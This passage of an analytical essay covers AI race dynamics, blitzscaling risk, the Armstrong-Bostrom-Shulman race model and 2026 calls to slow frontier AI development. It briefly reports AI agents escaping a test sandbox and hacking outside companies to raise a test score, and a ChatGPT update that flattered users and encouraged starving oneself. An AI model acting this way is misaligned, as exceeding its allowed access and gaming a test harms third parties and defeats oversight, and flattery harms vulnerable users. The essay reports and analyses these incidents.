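O'Reilly accepts that training is expensive, but he worries that investors who put in billions will want enormous returns, which the leading AI companies may be able to deliver only by crushing their competitors. He expects copyright settlements to favour the largest companies, since smaller ones cannot afford training data. He also argues that OpenAI competes with the developers who pay to use its models, taking over profitable uses such as programming before others have had time to explore them.

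The market has stayed more open than he feared in one respect, because customers have moved billions of dollars of spending between suppliers in months. But those suppliers all have very large backers. That fits his claim that access to capital decides who can compete, although the cost of training would limit the number of competitors even if investors were patient.

### Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

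O'Reilly also takes up Max von Thun's argument that partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers resemble "killer acquisitions", in which a dominant company buys a young firm before it can become a serious rival. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, partly by providing computing power.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined these three partnerships in a January 2025 report. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue and some influence over the developers, which had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other start-ups to get computing power.

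Authorities have mostly not tried to undo the deals. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced the company without controlling it. The same month the US Department of Justice, which had won a monopoly case against Google over internet search, dropped its proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies and asked instead for advance notice of new investments.

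The partnerships have since become less exclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic now each buy computing from several suppliers, so they are harder for any one supplier to control. However, if the same few companies own shares in competing developers, those shareholders have less to gain from a price war between the developers.

The European Commission has looked more closely at access than at prices. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites investigations into Meta's rules for other companies' AI chatbots on WhatsApp and into Google's use of online content for AI. A company that already dominates messaging or search could use that position to favour its own AI without selling it below cost.

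## Speed and public safety in the race between AI developers

Competition law protects customers and rivals, but fast growth can also hurt people who never chose to deal or compete with a company, like the woman an Uber test car killed as she crossed a road in Arizona.

Suppose a company can release a product now or test it for another month. Releasing it now brings in an extra $100 million but carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, five times the gain. But if the company has only $2 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $20 million. Releasing now therefore leaves it $80 million ahead on average.

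When a venture fund backs ten risky companies and nine fail, most of the people who lose money agreed to the risk, but people harmed by an AI accident would have had no say in it.

### Which risks a blitzscaler may leave alone

In *Responsible Blitzscaling*, a chapter of their book, Hoffman and Yeh accept that a fast-growing company has duties beyond obeying the law and making money for its shareholders. They sort risks by whether the company knows about them and whether they are systemic, and describe four possible responses. A systemic risk can damage or destroy a whole system, while a nonsystemic one affects at most part of it.

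| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Act decisively now | After a guest wrecked a host's home in 2011, Airbnb apologised and promised hosts up to $50,000 for damage |
| Patch now, fix properly later | PayPal paid for card fraud itself while it built better ways to detect it |
| Note the problem and commit to fixing it later | PayPal put off tackling illegal transactions while it had few payments |
| Let it burn | Any small risk that is unknown and nonsystemic |

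In the Airbnb and PayPal examples, the danger was to the company's own business, so the company had a strong reason to prevent it. Elsewhere in the chapter, Hoffman and Yeh discuss dangers to society. They warn that gene editing could let someone engineer a deadly pandemic, and they want companies to discuss such risks openly with regulators. An AI model that helped someone engineer a pandemic could cause a public disaster long before its developer lost sales.

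"Let it burn" is also hard to apply to AI. To leave an unknown risk alone, a company has to be confident that the risk is nonsystemic. Airbnb could guess that a bad guest would damage no more than one home, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

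Hoffman and Yeh advise a company in its fastest phase of growth to ask which problems will be impossible, not just difficult, to fix later, because a competitor may take the lead if the company stops to fix everything. A company that follows this advice will knowingly put off some problems that will be difficult to fix later.

### Books copied first and paid for later

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books while it was still a small company. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. The judge noted that Anthropic could have bought the books, and quoted chief executive Dario Amodei's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books, so it had a lawful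 alternative, though a slower one.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, about $3,000 a book. That was more than its revenue for the quarter. A year later, it would have been about eight days' revenue. Growth made the delayed bill easy to pay, but authors whose books the settlement didn't cover got nothing.

### A race in which everyone cuts precautions

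A careful developer may still take risks if its competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the one with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

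Suppose there are two developers and μ is 1. Success is worth $100 billion to the winner, and the loser gets nothing. The table shows one developer's average payoff, in billions of dollars, when each chooses either full precautions or a safety level of 0.75.

| | Rival takes every precaution | Rival cuts to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes every precaution | 50.0 | 28.1 |
| Developer cuts to 0.75 | 53.9 | 37.5 |

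If neither developer cuts precautions, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and expects $50 billion. If only one cuts, its chance rises to 72 percent, and 72 percent of $75 billion is about $54 billion. A developer also expects more by cutting if its rival has cut. So both cut, and each expects only $37.5 billion.

If they can choose any safety level, they go further. Lowering *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, where *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* among *n* equal teams. The gain and the cost balance when

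*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full precautions if this comes to more than 1. In the example *s* is 0.5. Disaster is as likely as not, and each developer expects only $25 billion.

| Developers | How much they mind losing (*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

More competitors make the race more dangerous, and less hostility makes it safer. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also makes it more dangerous. If the two developers in the first row know their own capabilities, or each other's, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

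The model exaggerates the value of winning for today's AI companies, because they have repeatedly overtaken one another and the loser still has a business. It also leaves out harm to the public, so the developers in the example would make the same choices even if a disaster cost bystanders $1 trillion.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users. The model also supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement to go hungry, ChatGPT gave it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

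OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake in detail. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model learns to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

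Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 6 from users, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 5.8. If the main signal counts for only 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.4 to 6.8.

Before release, the updated model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

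OpenAI doesn't blame haste, and its account doesn't prove that the release was rushed. But the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and when its evidence about this one conflicted, it released the update instead of investigating further. Waiting a few weeks would have done the company little harm.

Lee and Kim found that startups that scaled early did less A/B testing, which suggests that testing keeps a company from acting on enthusiasm alone. In this case, an A/B test helped cause the mistake because it measured what users liked, and users may give a thumbs-up to flattery that harms them.

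OpenAI reduced the problem late on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, then spent about a day restoring the old version. It promised to test for flattery and to block future releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. This resembled the patch-then-fix response Hoffman and Yeh describe, and it worked because OpenAI controlled every copy of the model.

### The open letter of July 2026

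Some mistakes by AI developers cannot be undone. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman told reporters that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training.

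A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the most advanced work. The Decoder noted that they did not ask for a pause. They disagreed on many other issues.

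Each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", according to the letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This pressure is the trap in the race model. But OpenAI had just unilaterally paused training for a time, so a company can withstand at least a short delay.

In the model, a developer can also benefit from slowing down alone if its rival believes the commitment. Suppose one of the two developers credibly commits to every precaution. The rival no longer faces a reckless competitor, so its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. The careful developer's expected payoff rises from $25 billion to $33 billion.

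With five developers, one company's restraint lowers the chance of disaster only from 80 to about 75 percent, because the other four still cut their precautions to about 0.25 and the careful company almost never wins. The AI race has at least four large American competitors as well as the Chinese developers, so it looks more like the five-developer case. The small effect of acting alone is a good reason to want an agreement, though a company can also use it as an excuse for cutting its own precautions.

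In September, the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws also called on developers to work together, saying in a statement that coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Amodei's plan

Competitors that agree to hold back their products usually break competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged that some forms of coordination would therefore need government support. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

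Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. That step slows it down only a little, and it has not made the same commitment to slow its development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

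On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements, listed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

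A 90-day wait after each new model would matter most if AI research speeds up. Suppose the next model takes six months to build, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. Ten generations would then take just under 12 months without the wait and 42 months with it, and no generation could take less than three months. If research didn't speed up, ten generations would take five years without the wait and seven and a half with it, which is 1.5 times as long rather than 3.5 times.

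One company could hardly adopt the 60-day wait alone, because a rival could release a competing model during it. Anthropic took nineteen days to respond to OpenAI's September model.

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" to such calls outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled in Congress, though that could change when Democrats take control in January.

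### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the former PayPal executive who now advises Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that cost $50 million a year to comply with would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million, but less than a tenth of 1 percent of Anthropic's. In July Altman had proposed an international body to certify AI companies, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that critics feared start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with certification.

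A delay that applies equally to everyone also helps whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its IPO when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself.

Amodei responds that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", as Fortune (2026) reported in August. This fairly describes the waiting period, which would bind only companies with the strongest models. It describes a general duty to assess and audit models less well, unless small developers are exempt. Anthropic has also promised its suppliers so much money that slower growth would be dangerous for it, which counts against the idea that it only wants to protect its lead.

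Sacks would rather the companies slow down voluntarily, without asking for anything in return. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wants them held accountable through product liability instead of a system of approvals. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

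Liability could make developers more careful without a regulator. If the winner in the two-developer race also had to pay $100 billion after a disaster, both developers would take every precaution. This works only if the company can pay and the victims can prove what happened. Liability suits a case like ChatGPT's flattery, but it would do much less to prevent an engineered pandemic, after which no company could compensate the dead, or damage that exceeds the company's assets.

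### Safety staff who left

Outsiders depend on a company's staff to learn how it treats risks, and several employees have left in public disputes. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

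David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

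Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, because the evidence is confidential. Information about a model's dangers often reveals what the model can do, so a developer has legitimate commercial reasons for secrecy, but that secrecy also hides its mistakes. This is the best argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, who could report problems without risking a job at the company.

In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI developers. Amodei's strategy depends on such people working for them. He says Anthropic attracts recruits through its safety practices and asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, which then copy the practices. He calls this a "race to the top".

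In the two-developer example, suppose a reputation for care brought in staff and customers worth $5 billion. A developer would then do better to keep every precaution if its rival did too ($55.0 billion, against $53.9 billion for cutting precautions). If the rival had already cut precautions, the developer would do better to cut them as well ($37.5 billion, against $33.1 billion for keeping them). A good reputation can therefore preserve high standards, but it has to be worth much more to restore them.

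### The case for speed

Delaying AI can also lead to more deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose new treatments would save a million lives a year, and a one-year delay would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 500 million people. The delay would save lives on average only if it reduced that risk by more than 0.2 percentage points.

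Whether slowing down makes AI safer depends on how developers use the extra time. Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how dangerous ones would behave. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong about that, a delay only postpones AI's benefits. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues for narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks instead of broad ones based on hypothetical risks.

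Better AI can also protect people from misuse. A model that finds old security flaws lets software companies repair them but also lets criminals exploit them. A developer can favour defenders by giving them the model first, but only while it is ahead of developers who would release a similar model to everyone.

Hoffman and Yeh argued in 2018 that a government which slows its own companies makes it easier for irresponsible ones abroad to take over new industries. Sacks applied this argument to China in June, when he warned that restricting access to American models would undercut Trump's strategy for the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones, and an American law could not recall them. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He opposes a general pause because he doesn't want authoritarian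 states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep American limits on chip exports to China while seeking an agreement on safety.

The argument from competition with China supports keeping a lead, but not moving at maximum speed at all times. An American developer a year ahead of its Chinese competitors could spend several months on safety and still be ahead. It could not do so if it feared another American company nineteen days behind, a problem that American law could solve.

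Finally, revenue pays for safety research, and researchers need access to advanced models to study how they fail. Amodei says that Anthropic has always put a substantial part of its effort into studying and reducing risks, and that a leading company has more influence over other companies. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The same revenue pays for stronger models, so growth makes the public safer only if safety research keeps up with them. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace because he feared that safety research would fall behind.
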